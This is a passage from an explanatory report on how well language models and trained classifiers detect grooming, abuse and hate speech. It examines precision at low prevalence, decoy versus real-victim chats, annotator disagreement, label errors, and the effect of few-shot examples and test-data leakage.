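| ChatGPT 4 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Llama 2 | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1.0 | 0.0 |

When the question mentioned grooming, the models were more likely to invent facts and to treat weak evidence as a warning sign. Claude 3 Opus was the most likely to find grooming that wasn't there. Even under the general prompt, it took one girl's liking for Justin Bieber's music as a sign that she was seeking male approval. In other runs, it warned about the abuse of a minor even though the prompt stated that both people were adults.

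Scores were lowest on the two explicit conversations between minors, but these scores need careful interpretation. Prosser and Edwards counted any finding of grooming in these conversations as an error. A platform would still have good reason to flag them under a different rule, so a model that flagged them as grooming would have correctly identified a need for action despite choosing the wrong category. Both versions of ChatGPT refused to discuss these two conversations at all. Gemini also refused under the general prompt, but it explained why and allowed further questions.

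Despite the thousands of answers collected, each study used only eight conversations, which the researchers picked by hand. Repeating a question ten times shows whether a model is consistent but not how it would do on other conversations, so neither study provides a usable estimate of recall or the false-alarm rate.

The effect of naming grooming matters for few-shot prompts, which nearly always name the harm. The Roblox prompt names grooming and instructs the model to detect chat unsafe for minors. Kaushik and colleagues did not try a more neutral wording, so nobody knows how many of their false alarms it would have prevented.

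No one seems to have published a test of the best models of late 2026 on labelled grooming chat. *CAREBench* (2026), a benchmark of child-safety risks, scores models on their own replies to prompts, but a model that replies safely to a child could still be poor at labelling other people's conversations. The Roblox study is the most recent test of labelling. As in the second Bristol study, the model found a great deal of harm that people did not. Newer models may well do better, but measuring this would mean either sending children's messages to the companies that host the models or persuading those companies to run the test.

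### Adult decoys in place of children

Most research on detecting grooming relies on chats in which an adult posed as the child. Computer scientists often use the Perverted Justice transcripts because they are public, according to *Generating A Crowdsourced Conversation Dataset to Combat Cybergrooming* (2024). PAN12, a widely used dataset from a 2012 competition to identify sexual predators, also takes its grooming chats from decoy operations. An and colleagues point out that several countries prohibit even obtaining logs of sexual chats with minors, so researchers there can't work with real cases outside a criminal investigation.

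Real transcripts exist, mostly in police files. Ringenberg, Seigfried-Spellar and Rayz (2021), in *Implications of Using Internet Sting Corpora to Approximate Underage Victims*, obtained some from US law enforcement agencies and compared three groups of 20 chats. The offender was talking to a real child in the first group, a Perverted Justice volunteer in the second, and a police officer posing as a child in the third. The chats with volunteers averaged 1,425 lines, those with real victims 523 and those with police 257.

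The chats also differed in content. The age gap came up in 95% of the volunteers' chats and 90% of the police chats, but in only 35% of the chats with real victims. Questions about sexual history appeared in 95%, 75% and 50% respectively. Ringenberg and colleagues suggest that real victims often already knew the offender, so neither needed to mention age. Volunteers and police, who were collecting evidence, pressed offenders to explain vague remarks and state their intentions. The researchers did not see real victims do this. Real victims also ended uncomfortable exchanges faster and refused more firmly.

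The comparison covered only 60 chats, many of the police transcripts were incomplete, and one person annotated most of the material alone. The researchers found no significant difference between the groups for eight other tactics, including coercion and discussion of images, but real differences could easily go undetected in samples this small.

If the pattern holds, tests on decoy chats probably overstate recall. A model can recognise a decoy chat from a stated age gap and an offender drawn into stating his aims, but a real child's chat will often contain neither. The Bristol prompts made the task even easier by supplying the ages.

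The way a decoy dataset was assembled can also make detection look easier. In An and colleagues' test set, the grooming chats come from ChatCoder2 and average about 2,050 turns, while the normal chats come from PAN12 and average 36. A program that flagged every long chat would do well on this set without detecting any grooming. The difference in length also inflates the recall of any detector that reads a chat turn by turn and stops at the first warning, because a long chat gives it far more chances to raise one.

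An and colleagues also found that labelling a whole chat as grooming can cause the trained model to raise many false alarms. They trained a small language model, RoBERTa, to monitor chats and flag grooming. When every turn in a grooming chat was labelled "risky", the model caught all 69 grooming chats, but only 1% of its flags were right, which means it also flagged more than half of the normal chats. When they labelled only the turns in which the offender was building up to abuse, recall stayed at 100% and precision rose to 63%. Much of a grooming chat is ordinary conversation, and the first model had learned to flag it. The same could happen with a few-shot prompt if the examples are long excerpts that don't mark which lines matter.

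Some researchers address the shortage of data by creating more. Waezi and Fani, in *Enhancing Online Grooming Detection via Backtranslation Augmentation*, translated predatory chats into other languages and back to produce paraphrases, and report that this improved detection. Paraphrases vary the wording, but they can't add behaviour that was missing from the original chats, and any chat that involved a decoy still does after paraphrasing. Better data would probably require computer scientists to work with the psychologists and police who have access to real cases. That cooperation seems uncommon, since *Toward Integrated Solutions* (2025), a review of the field, found that research on online grooming was split between studies of behaviour and work on detection.

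### Grading the risk

Researchers at Purdue University tried, in two papers, to grade the risk of grooming in a few messages at a time. Most detectors instead label a whole conversation as grooming or not. A label that depends on the complete chat comes too late to prevent much, and a yes-or-no label doesn't help a moderator decide what to read first.

Bihani, Ringenberg and Rayz (2025), in *Evaluating Language Models on Grooming Risk Estimation Using Fuzzy Theory*, started from human annotations of twelve tactics, such as compliments, requests for images, secrecy and coercion. For every run of three messages, each tactic scores 0 if absent, 0.5 if partly present and 1 if fully present. The risk score is the total:

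risk score = s₁ + s₂ + … + s₁₂

The researchers then sorted the scores into three grades: moderate, significant and severe. A score can belong partly to several grades, which is what "fuzzy" means here. Its degree of membership in a grade depends on its distance from that grade's centre, *m*:

membership = φ(risk score − m), where φ(z) = e^(−z²/2) ÷ √(2π)

The centres are 0.2 for moderate, 1 for significant and 2 for severe. The researchers raised the moderate value to the power of 0.2 and squared the severe one, then assigned the highest grade with a value above 0.5. The published formula can't be exactly what they used, because the function φ never exceeds 0.40 and so no text could reach the significant or severe grade. They presumably rescaled φ, but the exact boundaries between the grades are unclear.

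A second weakness is that the score counts all tactics equally. An instance of coercion adds one point, the same as a compliment. Three messages that contain only a serious threat would therefore score lower than three that contain a compliment, some bragging and a question about family.

Bihani and colleagues trained SBERT, a small language model that turns sentences into lists of numbers, to predict the risk score. They trained and tested it separately on chats with real victims, decoys and police. The errors were much larger where the risk was severe. For real victims, the mean squared error was 9.1 on severe text and 1.3 on moderate text, so a typical prediction was off by about three points on severe text and one on moderate text. Some of this difference is expected, because models trained this way tend to predict scores close to the average. But when the researchers read the worst errors,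 they found that many severe passages contained no explicit language. The offenders had used indirect and apparently innocent wording, which the model missed.

In *A Fuzzy Evaluation of Sentence Encoders on Grooming Risk Classification*, Bihani and Rayz (2025) had three small models predict the risk grade from four messages at a time. On chats with real victims, SBERT's F1 was 0.90 for moderate risk, 0.39 for significant and 0.74 for severe. On decoy chats, the scores were 0.84, 0.26 and 0.67. The middle grade was the hardest to predict in both sets of chats, which is a problem for early intervention because a moderator would most want a reliable warning at that grade. The decoy chats contained more misspellings, abbreviations and other words outside the models' vocabulary, which may partly explain their lower scores.

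These results come from small models that the researchers trained for the task, and a large model with a written codebook may handle indirect language better. Every message in both papers came from a conversation with an offender, so the scores can't be used to estimate false alarms on harmless chat. The researchers also didn't train a model on decoy chats and test it on real victims' chats, which would be the most direct way to measure how much using decoys lowers performance.

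## Tests on abuse and hate speech, and the human labels they are scored against

Tests on abuse and hate speech often find low precision, but some have found high precision. In two studies from 2025, about nine in ten of GPT-4.1's flags were correct, compared with about one in three for the best model in the Roblox test. Abuse was common in the comments used in both 2025 studies, which accounts for much of the difference. All these scores also depend on the reference labels, and people often disagree about what counts as abuse.

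### Two tests with high precision

The YouTube set that Muminovic used contains 5,080 comments on four videos, 1,334 of them harmful. Muminovic prompted the models to say whether a comment contained "cyberbullying, harassment, or harmful language", without defining these terms or giving examples. *Large Language Models for Toxic Language Detection in Low-Resource Balkan Languages* (Muminovic and Kadric Muminovic, 2025) tested the same models and the older GPT-3.5 Turbo on 4,500 Serbian, Croatian and Bosnian comments from YouTube and TikTok. Each model classified each comment once on its own and once with a short handwritten description of the video. The last column of the table shows the precision estimated with the prevalence formula if only 1% of comments were harmful.

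| Test set and prevalence | Model | Prompt | Precision | Recall | Precision at 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube, 26% | GPT-4.1 | Zero-shot | 88.7% | 84.1% | 18% |
| YouTube, 26% | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Zero-shot | 76.7% | 87.5% | 9% |
| YouTube, 26% | Claude 3 Opus | Zero-shot | 92.0% | 72.0% | 25% |
| Balkan, 51% | GPT-4.1 | Zero-shot | 94.0% | 58.2% | 13% |
| Balkan, 51% | GPT-4.1 | Zero-shot with video description | 93.8% | 69.2% | 13% |
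| Balkan, 51% | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Zero-shot | 87.5% | 60.3% | 6% |
| Balkan, 51% | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Zero-shot with video description | 85.6% | 78.5% | 5% |
| Balkan, 51% | Claude 3 Opus | Zero-shot | 93.5% | 51.7% | 12% |
| Balkan, 51% | Claude 3 Opus | Zero-shot with video description | 89.7% | 62.6% | 8% |

GPT-4.1 did worse on the Balkan comments than on the YouTube ones, even though its precision was higher. Its false-alarm rate was about 4% on both sets, but it missed far more of the Balkan abuse. Its precision was higher only because half of the Balkan comments were toxic, a larger share than in the YouTube set. If toxic comments had been as common as in the YouTube set, precision on the Balkan comments would have been about 84%.

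Describing the video in the prompt raised average recall across the four models from 59% to 72%. It raised GPT-4.1's false-alarm rate only slightly but doubled Claude's, from 3.8% to 7.5%. The two researchers labelled the comments themselves and knew the videos, so a model that saw only the comment had less information than they did. All four models missed the comment "Why did they elect a sick person?" until the prompt explained that it was about a politician struggling in an interview. The description could also mislead models. Under a football video, someone joked that a player deserved veteran status for a foul that stopped a counter-attack, and two models flagged the joke only after reading what the video was about.

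Other tests have found much lower precision. When von Cossel gave six models a one-line instruction to identify illegal incitement, recall was between 89% and 100%, but precision was only 28% to 37%. In *Two Wrongs, No Right*, the open-weight model Mistral flagged 60.4% of the non-hateful tweets as hate speech. About 43% of the tweets were hateful, so Mistral's precision could not have exceeded 56% even if it had caught every hateful tweet. When asked about offensive language, Zephyr instead missed 72.9% of the offensive tweets and flagged only 3.1% of the harmless ones.

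### How much annotators disagree

The two YouTube annotators agreed on 91% of comments before discussing the rest. GPT-4.1 differed from the final labels on 7% of comments, which is less than the 9% on which the annotators disagreed with each other, but this doesn't make it more reliable than they were. Each disagreement ended with one annotator giving way, so on average an annotator differed from the final labels on about 4.5% of comments. Muminovic reports a kappa of 0.83 for the two annotators, but 91% agreement on a set that is about a quarter harmful would give roughly 0.77.

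Annotators often agree less than this. For *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) paid six German speakers to identify hostility to immigrants in TikTok comments. Agreement was 0.43 to 0.49 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that works for more than two annotators. In an earlier pilot with a single overall question, agreement was only 0.175 on a comparable measure. The researchers then split the question in two, asking first whether the comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy and then whether it portrayed these groups negatively. An unclear codebook had probably caused some of the original disagreement, and most of what remained was about the second question.

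Agreement between annotators can look high because harm is rare. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues, 2026), crowd workers labelled posts about the 2024 US election. Pairs of workers agreed about hate speech on 91% of posts, but their average kappa was only 0.32, because most of that agreement was on posts without hate speech. Politics also had a small effect, as workers who were more conservative labelled more posts as hate speech. Sixteen of the 34 workers were liberal and six were conservative, so a different group might have produced somewhat different reference labels.

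When annotators disagree, even a competent person can score poorly against their majority. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, calculate the score of a rater who picks the majority label 90% of the time. At 1% prevalence, that rater's expected precision is 8%, no better than most of the models in the table's last column. This assumes the rater is equally likely to disagree with the majority on harmful and harmless items. Real raters probably agree with the majority more often on plainly harmless messages such as "good game", which would raise their precision. Still, a model's low score is hard to interpret without the score of a person who did the same task and whose labels were not part of the reference.

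### How label errors lower measured precision

Even a perfect classifier can have poor measured precision if annotators overlook some harmful messages. Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 messages are harmful and that the classifier flags exactly those. The annotators overlook 400 of them and label everything else correctly. They are right about 99.6% of all messages, but only 600 of the classifier's 1,000 flags match their labels, so its measured precision is 60%. If half of the messages were harmful, the same 400 oversights would reduce its measured precision only to 99.2%.

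Errors in the other direction lower measured recall. Suppose the annotators also label 0.5% of the harmless messages as harmful. This adds 495 messages that the classifier rightly did not flag, so its measured recall is 600 ÷ 1,095, or 55%. For a perfect classifier, two rules always hold:

measured precision = the annotators' own recall

measured recall = the annotators' own precision

Label errors can also make a model look better than it is. If annotators miss a veiled insult and the model also classifies it as harmless, the model's answer is scored as correct.

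Annotators' oversights are unlikely to explain most of the false alarms in the Roblox test. If gpt-oss-120b's true precision were 80%, about 309 of its 437 false alarms would be unsafe conversations, and the annotators would have missed more than half of all the unsafe conversations in the sample. They probably did better than that, because two people read every conversation and discussed their disagreements.

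### Rechecking the labels

*HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026) compared one model with two sets of human labels. HateBench is a 2025 benchmark of texts about 34 identity groups. Language models wrote the texts, often in response to prompts designed to defeat their safeguards, and people labelled them. GPT-5-mini relabelled the texts and matched the human label on 86.4% of them. It labelled as hateful 748 texts that people had labelled "non-hate", and as harmless 270 that people had labelled "hate". Against the human labels, its precision was 81.7% and its recall 91.8%.

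The 748 texts could be the model's false positives or hateful texts that the annotators missed. A second comparison suggests that many were false positives. The researchers generated new texts in the same way and labelled 900 of them by hand. GPT-5-mini labelled 58 texts hateful that people had labelled non-hateful, and 19 non-hateful that people had labelled hateful. Its precision was 78.5% and its recall 91.9%, close to the earlier figures. If careless labelling in the original benchmark had caused most of the disagreement, the new labels should have reduced it. More likely, GPT-5-mini labels a wider range of texts as hateful than either group of annotators did, although only rereading the 748 texts could show how many were mislabelled.

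Some of the texts may have no clear right answer. GPT-5-mini disagreed with people on 28.9% of the original texts by OPT, a small older model, but on 6.2% of those by GPT-3.5. Becker and colleagues note that small models sometimes produced nonsense.

Rereading did find many doubtful labels in another dataset. A classifier's output in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) differed from the labels on 597 of 1,922 posts from HateXplain, a crowdsourced dataset of posts labelled hateful, offensive or normal. Two researchers reread those 597 posts and judged 335 of the labels problematic. Counting all 335 in the classifier's favour would raise its accuracy from 69% to 86%.

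Counting the classifier as right wherever the label was problematic would overstate its performance. The researchers reread only posts on which the classifier and the label disagreed, so corrections could only help the classifier. Some labels that it matched are probably wrong too, and correcting those would lower its score. Even where a label was problematic, the classifier's answer could also be wrong, since there were three categories.

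### How the treatment of disputed items changes scores

The same model output can score high or low on precision depending on how researchers treat items that annotators disagree on. For *Explain the Flag*, Liartis, Kaldeli and colleagues (2026) recruited 18 volunteers from organisations working on hate speech, digital rights and online safety. Each of 1,600 English, French and Greek tweets went to three volunteers, who answered "Yes", "Unsure" or "No" when asked whether it was hate speech.

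The researchers built four sets of reference labels from these answers. The permissive set counts a tweet as hateful only if all three people said "Yes", and the strict set counts it as harmless only if all three said "No". (The paper's text swaps the two formulas, but its published statistics fit these definitions.) The table shows the results for Claude Sonnet 3.7 on English tweets, with a definition of hate speech in the prompt but no examples.

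| Treatment of disputed tweets | Share of tweets labelled hateful | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive: counted as harmless | 27% | 52% | 83% |
| Majority: labelled by the balance of answers | 50% | 93% | 76% |
| Strict: counted as hateful | 64% | 99% | 67% |
| Dropped | 43% | 99% | 83% |

Claude's answers are the same in every row. The published percentages imply that it flagged 83% of the tweets that all three people called hateful, a little over half of the disputed tweets, and about 1% of those that all three called harmless. Nearly all of its false alarms under the permissive rule were therefore tweets on which people had disagreed or been unsure. The precision of the researchers' full system, which also used a dictionary of derogatory terms, varied just as much, from 47% under the permissive rule to 98% under the strict one.

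The effect depends on how many items are disputed. In French, where annotators disagreed or were unsure about only 17% of tweets, precision with the same prompt was 79% under the permissive rule and 97% under the strict one. Disagreement can't explain all of the false alarms in Greek, because Claude also flagged about 12% of the tweets that all three annotators had called harmless.

Dropping disputed items raises scores because it removes the hardest items to classify. In the English test, dropping them gave the precision of the strict rule and the recall of the permissive one. Moderators still have to decide what to do with such messages in live traffic, so a score that excludes them overstates how well the model will work in practice.

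Von Cossel also dropped disputed items. Two lay annotators had labelled 1,000 posts, and the main results use only the 868 on which they agreed. A legal expert also reviewed about a tenth of the 1,000 posts, and von Cossel scored the models again on 102 posts with the expert's labels. With a separate question for each legal element, GPT-4o's precision was 83% against the lay labels but only 62% against the expert's. Mistral Large's precision fell from 86% to 53%. Von Cossel suggests that the expert's sample contained more borderline posts, because the disputed ones had been removed from the lay set. The expert may also have applied the law differently.

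The expert comparison is too small to measure the effect. Only nine of the 102 posts were illegal. GPT-4o flagged 13 posts and was right about eight, so its true precision could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 82%. Precision fell for all six models with this method, but they were tested on the same few posts.

Settling disagreements by discussion or majority vote keeps the disputed items but hides the fact that people disagreed. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) gives the example of a comment that three people call non-hateful and two call hateful. A majority vote labels it non-hateful, so a model that flags it is marked wrong, even though two of the five people would agree with the model. Elangovan and colleagues argue that even an adjudicator's decision is one more opinion, because another adjudicator might have decided differently.

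They recommend scoring items separately by how much the annotators agreed. In their test on chest X-rays, independent radiologists averaged an F1 of 0.89 on the more common findings when the reference radiologists were nearly or fully unanimous, but 0.55 across findings when the reference panel had split three to two. At spotting medical devices, people beat the models by more than 22 points on the clear cases but did slightly worse than them on the disputed ones. A single overall score would have hidden much of that gap. For abuse detection, researchers could report precision and recall on unanimous items and, separately, the share of disputed items that the model flags.

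### Labelling errors, differences of definition and true mistakes

A false alarm is a labelling error if the message is harmful under the annotators' own codebook, and the remedy is to correct the label. *HateXScore* (2026) gives an example from Latent Hatred, a dataset of implicit hate speech. The post "hate white people" is labelled "non-hateful", so when Google's Gemma model flagged it, the result counted as a false alarm.

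False alarms can also occur when the model and the annotators use different definitions of harm. The YouTube prompt asked about "harmful language", but the annotators counted only bullying, sustained harassment, severe personal insults and death-related threats. GPT-4.1 flagged "Can't sing for nothing!!!!", which is arguably harmful language but not a severe insult. The prompt's broader wording therefore probably caused some of the false alarms in that test.

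Legal definitions can differ even more from everyday ones. Most people would call a post hateful if it said Germans were a subhuman race who deserve to be wiped out. Von Cossel argues that such a post isn't punishable under the provision in question because Germans, as the majority in Germany, do not face a realistic threat of exclusion, so the post is unlikely to disturb the public peace. Most of the models also flagged Holocaust denial, which German law bans under a different provision. Defining the category in the prompt may not be enough to override the criteria for harm that a model already applies. GPT-4o reached 34% precision when given full legal definitions in one long prompt, compared with 37% for the one-line instruction.

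Datasets differ in their definitions too. Liartis and colleagues relabelled tweets from existing datasets, and their majority labels matched the originals for only 66% of the English tweets, 57% of the French and 72% of the Greek, so a model that reproduced one set of labels perfectly would score poorly on the other. The researchers attribute the mismatch partly to definitions, since the Greek dataset covered offensive language in general, and partly to possible errors in the original labels.

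Some flagged messages, like the joke about the footballer, are harmless under every reasonable codebook. These are the only false alarms that are clearly model errors, and a better definition may not prevent them.

Telling these cases apart requires people to reread a sample of items with the codebook, without seeing the original label or the model's answer. The sample should include items on which the model and the label agreed, so that the check can also find errors that favoured the model. Muminovic had two annotators review whether the human label should stand in 200 disagreements, but the paper doesn't report how many labels they would have changed. *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic comments in context, similarly sorted disagreements among its own annotators into errors, cases where both answers were correct, direct consequences of an earlier disagreement, and cases that fit none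 of these. Choosing a category was often hard because one judgement about a comment depended on another.

### Whether a model can correct its annotators

There is a strong argument against using a model to correct trained annotators. Within a given project, hate speech is whatever the codebook covers, as understood by the people trained to apply it, rather than a physical property that a better instrument could detect. On this view, a model label that differs from their considered judgement is wrong by definition. Treating the difference as evidence against the annotators would replace the project's definition with the model's.

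Some evidence supports relying on human labels. Hakimi and colleagues had an expert label 120 of their TikTok comments without seeing the crowd's answers. The expert agreed with the crowd's majority on 88.3% of them, and on 96.3% of those where the crowd was unanimous. The expert also agreed with individual crowd workers more than the workers agreed with each other (average kappa of 0.65, compared with 0.47). This suggests that the workers shared a standard that a majority vote could recover. Hakimi and colleagues conclude that people remain essential for evaluation, even though they found model labels useful for training classifiers.

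Using a model's labels as the reference can also favour similar models. Becker and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to label their new texts, and OpenAI's moderation model then scored best among the hate-speech detectors on every measure. On the original texts with human labels, another detector had a slightly higher F1. They suspect that the result comes from using OpenAI models for both labelling and detection. Agreement between models doesn't prove that their labels are accurate. In Wang and colleagues' study, pairs of models had an average kappa of 0.62 on hate speech, about twice the human figure, but a majority vote of three models found on average only 64% of the posts that most human annotators had called hate speech.

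The argument holds for how a category is defined, but not for annotators' slips. An annotator who overlooks a threat at the end of a long shift has departed from the codebook and would probably change the label on a second reading. A model can find such slips without any authority over the definition, because a person still makes the correction. The argument also assumes that trained people share one understanding of the category. The volunteers in the three-language study worked on hate speech and related problems, yet on 29% of English tweets at least one answered "Yes" and another "No".

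It is weaker still for grooming. Grooming means building a child's trust in order to abuse them, so it depends on the adult's intent. Annotators who see only a few lines of chat can misjudge that intent, however well they know the codebook, and a police investigation could prove both them and the model wrong.

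## What examples in the prompt change, and what fine-tuning adds

When a model and the annotators define harm differently, a few labelled examples in the prompt can show the model what a written definition leaves vague. In tests, adding examples has helped some models and made others worse. Often the examples mainly changed how readily a model flagged text and did little to help it tell harmful text from harmless text. Fine-tuned models have scored higher in some tests, but fine-tuning needs far more labelled data, ideally from the setting where the classifier will run.

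### What examples can do

Examples can show how the codebook applies to borderline cases. A rule against threats doesn't settle whether "I'll destroy you next round" counts as one in a gaming chat, but an example in the prompt that labels the sentence "harmless" does. Bonagiri, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Social Media Platforms*, asked several models to judge whether a YouTube video was harmful from its title. Examples raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy from 69% to 79%, whereas definitions of the harm categories added at most 0.37 percentage points.

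Examples can also set the format of the output. If each example is followed by a label such as "Decision: harmful", the model will usually answer in the same form, which makes its answers easier for software to parse.

Adding examples to the prompt can make a model's labels more consistent without making them more accurate. *When Hate Meets Facts* (Ocampo, Caselli and Ceolin, 2026) tested 12 open-weight models on deciding whether claims deserved fact-checking. With one example of each label in the prompt, most models varied less between repeated runs. On claims from hateful messages, however, nine of the 12 agreed less often with a human annotator than they had without examples. The largest model, Command R 104B, recognised 55% of the claims worth checking without examples and only 10% with them, because it labelled almost everything as non-factual when given examples.

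Third, examples can make a model more or less likely to use a given label, and that last result is an extreme case. In harm detection, examples can raise or lower the number of flags even when the codebook stays the same.

### The choice, order and balance of examples

In 2021, Zhao and colleagues showed that GPT-3 favoured whichever label was most common among the examples or came last in the prompt. Other researchers found that same year that reordering the same examples could greatly change a model's accuracy.

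The order of the examples still mattered for the models that Bonagiri and colleagues tested, which date from about 2023 and 2024. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini did better when the examples most similar to the new title came just before it. Mistral 7B and Llama 2 13B did better when the examples stayed in the order the selection method had picked them.

Forcing equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples usually gave lower accuracy than choosing the most relevant ones regardless of label. One likely reason is that a harmful title tends to resemble other harmful titles, so the labels of its closest matches help to classify it. This result may not hold for a prompt that uses the same examples for every item, where an uneven mix of labels gives no information about the item being classified. The number of examples hardly mattered, and GPT-4o mini reached about 78% accuracy with either 8 or 14.

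These biases may well be smaller in the best models of late 2026. Researchers can check their own model by having it label a few hundred items twice, reversing the order of the prompt examples the second time, and counting how many labels change.

### The Roblox comparison

Kaushik and Hasan tested all four of their models with and without examples. The examples were short excerpts from conversations that models had missed, wrongly flagged or classified correctly.

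Precision and recall alone can't show whether examples made a model better at recognising harm. Suppose that a model gives each conversation a hidden score for how harmful it looks, and flags those above a cutoff. Lowering the cutoff raises recall and the false-alarm rate together, although the model is no better at telling the two kinds of conversation apart. Signal detection theory, a branch of statistics about yes-or-no judgements, measures that ability separately:

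d′ = z(recall) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. If the scores of safe and unsafe conversations follow bell curves of equal width, d′ is the distance between their averages, in standard deviations. Guessing gives a d′ of 0, and moving the cutoff leaves d′ unchanged. For gpt-oss-120b with examples, d′ is 0.57 − (−0.64), or 1.21.

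The false-alarm rates and d′ below are calculations from the published precision, recall and class sizes.

| Model | Examples | Recall | False-alarm rate | Precision | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | No | 73.5% | 36% | 26.1% | 1.00 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Yes | 71.4% | 26% | 31.9% | 1.21 |
| Mistral 7B | No | 46.3% | 31% | 20.3% | 0.40 |
| Mistral 7B | Yes | 86.4% | 64% | 18.6% | 0.73 |
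| Llama 4 | No | 81.5% | 67% | 17.3% | 0.46 |
| Llama 4 | Yes | 59.6% | 35% | 22.6% | 0.63 |
| Phi-4 | No | 40.1% | 14% | 32.1% | 0.81 |
| Phi-4 | Yes | 42.2% | 13% | 35.5% | 0.92 |

Mistral's recall nearly doubled to 86%, but mostly because it flagged more text overall, including harmless text. If the examples had only lowered its cutoff for flagging, its false-alarm rate at that recall would have been about 76%. The actual rate was 64%, so the model also got somewhat better at telling harmful text from harmless text. Llama 4's flags fell from about 1,360 to about 760. Both models apparently received the same examples, so a prompt that makes one model flag more text may make another flag less.

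The result for gpt-oss-120b looks more like a real gain, because its false-alarm rate fell by about ten points while its recall fell by only two. But the comparison has a problem, because the model's published recall without examples doesn't correspond to any whole number out of the 287 unsafe conversations. It matches 191 out of 260, so some reference labels may have changed between the two runs. If so, the false-alarm rate without examples was about 31%, and the gain in d′ was about half as large. Either way, the practical benefit would be small where harm is rare. At 1% prevalence, precision would rise from about 2% to 2.7%.

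Adding examples to the prompt barely changed Phi-4's results. It found six more unsafe conversations and raised 23 fewer false alarms, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Examples taken from the test data

All these gains may be inflated, because the examples came from the test conversations. The four recall figures for prompts with examples correspond to whole numbers out of 287, so the conversations that supplied the examples almost certainly stayed in the test.

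This inflates scores in two ways. The direct one is that the prompt contains the answers to some test items. Kaushik and Hasan don't report how many examples they used, but a handful could account for most of the six extra items Phi-4 found, though not for Mistral's 115.

The second effect is harder to measure. Researchers who write a prompt to correct a model's errors on a particular dataset will fix some problems peculiar to that dataset. For example, excerpts that teach a model one group of players' slang would help with other conversations from the same server, but not with those from a different game.

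Choosing the best of several prompts also inflates the measured score, even when no example has leaked. If eight prompts all had a true recall of 70% and their errors were independent, the best would score about 74% on 287 unsafe conversations by chance.

The remedy is to take examples from one set of labelled items, compare prompts on a second, and compute the final score on an unused third. The first set can be small. Setting aside 100 of the Roblox conversations would have supplied about 15 unsafe ones to choose from and barely weakened the test.

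When a system retrieves examples separately for each test item, researchers should also remove exact copies of the test items from the pool of examples before testing. People often post the same short messages in chat, so the labelled message most similar to a test item may be identical to it.

### Results from other tests

Adding examples to the prompt made GPT-4 worse at classifying gaming chat. *Efficient Toxicity Detection in Gaming Chats* (Tereshchenko and Hämäläinen, 2025) tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on 100 messages from the game Dota 2, 32 of them toxic. One prompt had no examples, a second had the same five randomly chosen examples for every message, and a third had the five labelled messages most similar to the one being classified. The counts below were calculated from the published percentages.

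| Model | Examples | Toxic messages found (of 32) | False alarms (of 68) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | None | 29 | 6 |
| GPT-4 | Five fixed | 25 | 10 |
| GPT-4 | Five retrieved | 30 | 10 |
| GPT-3.5 | None | 27 | 16 |
| GPT-3.5 | Five fixed | 30 | 31 |
| GPT-3.5 | Five retrieved | 31 | 32 |

With the fixed examples, GPT-3.5 flagged three more toxic messages and 15 more non-toxic ones. Its d′, which measures how well it separates the two, stayed about the same (1.7 without examples and 1.6 with them). Three of the five examples were toxic, so the increase in flags fits the earlier finding that models favour the most common label in the prompt.

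That bias can't explain GPT-4's result, because GPT-4 flagged 35 messages both with and without the fixed examples. More of those flags were wrong when it had the examples. They may have interfered with a distinction that it already made well. The five examples may also have been poor ones, since the researchers tried only one random set. The difference is eight messages out of 100, so it is little more than a reason to test a prompt without examples too.

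*Leveraging the Potential of Prompt Engineering for Hate Speech Detection* (Prome, Tamiti and Barua, 2025) found that Llama 2 7B gained little from 4, 8 or 16 examples in the prompt. However, the model had mostly refused to answer without examples, so the result is a poor guide to models that do answer.

The best results for examples come from the test on YouTube titles. Adding examples to the prompt raised accuracy by roughly five to ten points, and GPT-4o mini and GPT-3.5 both reached about 78%. Perspective scored 50% and OpenAI's moderation tool 56% on this set, in which half of the videos were harmful.

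Those two tools were not hard to beat. Perspective's published precision and recall imply that it flagged about 97% of the harmless titles, so its cutoff must have been far too low. The dataset also covers clickbait and addictive content such as gambling, which Perspective was not designed to detect. The comparison between prompts with and without examples is more informative, but one of the three votes that decided each reference label came from a language model, which may have favoured similar models.

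The method also needs more labels than the term "few-shot" suggests. Each prompt contained 8 to 14 examples, but the software chose them separately for each title from a larger labelled collection. A project with only a dozen labelled messages can't do this, and its results may be closer to those of GPT-4 with five fixed examples.

### Errors that examples may not remove

Better prompting may not fix errors that arise because a category is ambiguous. In *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these errors from the model's own mistakes. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-5 on four educational tasks, such as grading how far a teacher's reply builds on a student's remark. The prompts ranged from a bare codebook to versions that software had optimised with up to 300 labelled items. Two graduate students labelled a small sample using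 the same instructions, and the researchers used the students' error rate to estimate how ambiguous each task was.

If people get a share *h* of items wrong and the model gets a share *m* wrong, the method divides the model's errors as follows:

errors due to the task = h × m ÷ (h + m)

errors due to the model = m − errors due to the task

Xu and colleagues separated errors due to the model from errors due to the task, both for confusions between neighbouring categories and for larger errors. Several prompting methods reduced the errors due to the model, as did switching from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, but the errors due to the task hardly changed.

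The formula itself produces much of this pattern. Suppose people get 10% of items wrong and a better prompt cuts the model's errors from 30% to 20%. Under the formula, errors due to the task then fall from 7.5% to 6.7%, and errors due to the model from 22.5% to 13.3%. More than nine-tenths of the improvement therefore counts as a fall in errors due to the model, whatever caused it. The formula also uses only the overall error rates, so it can't show whether people and the model got the same items wrong.

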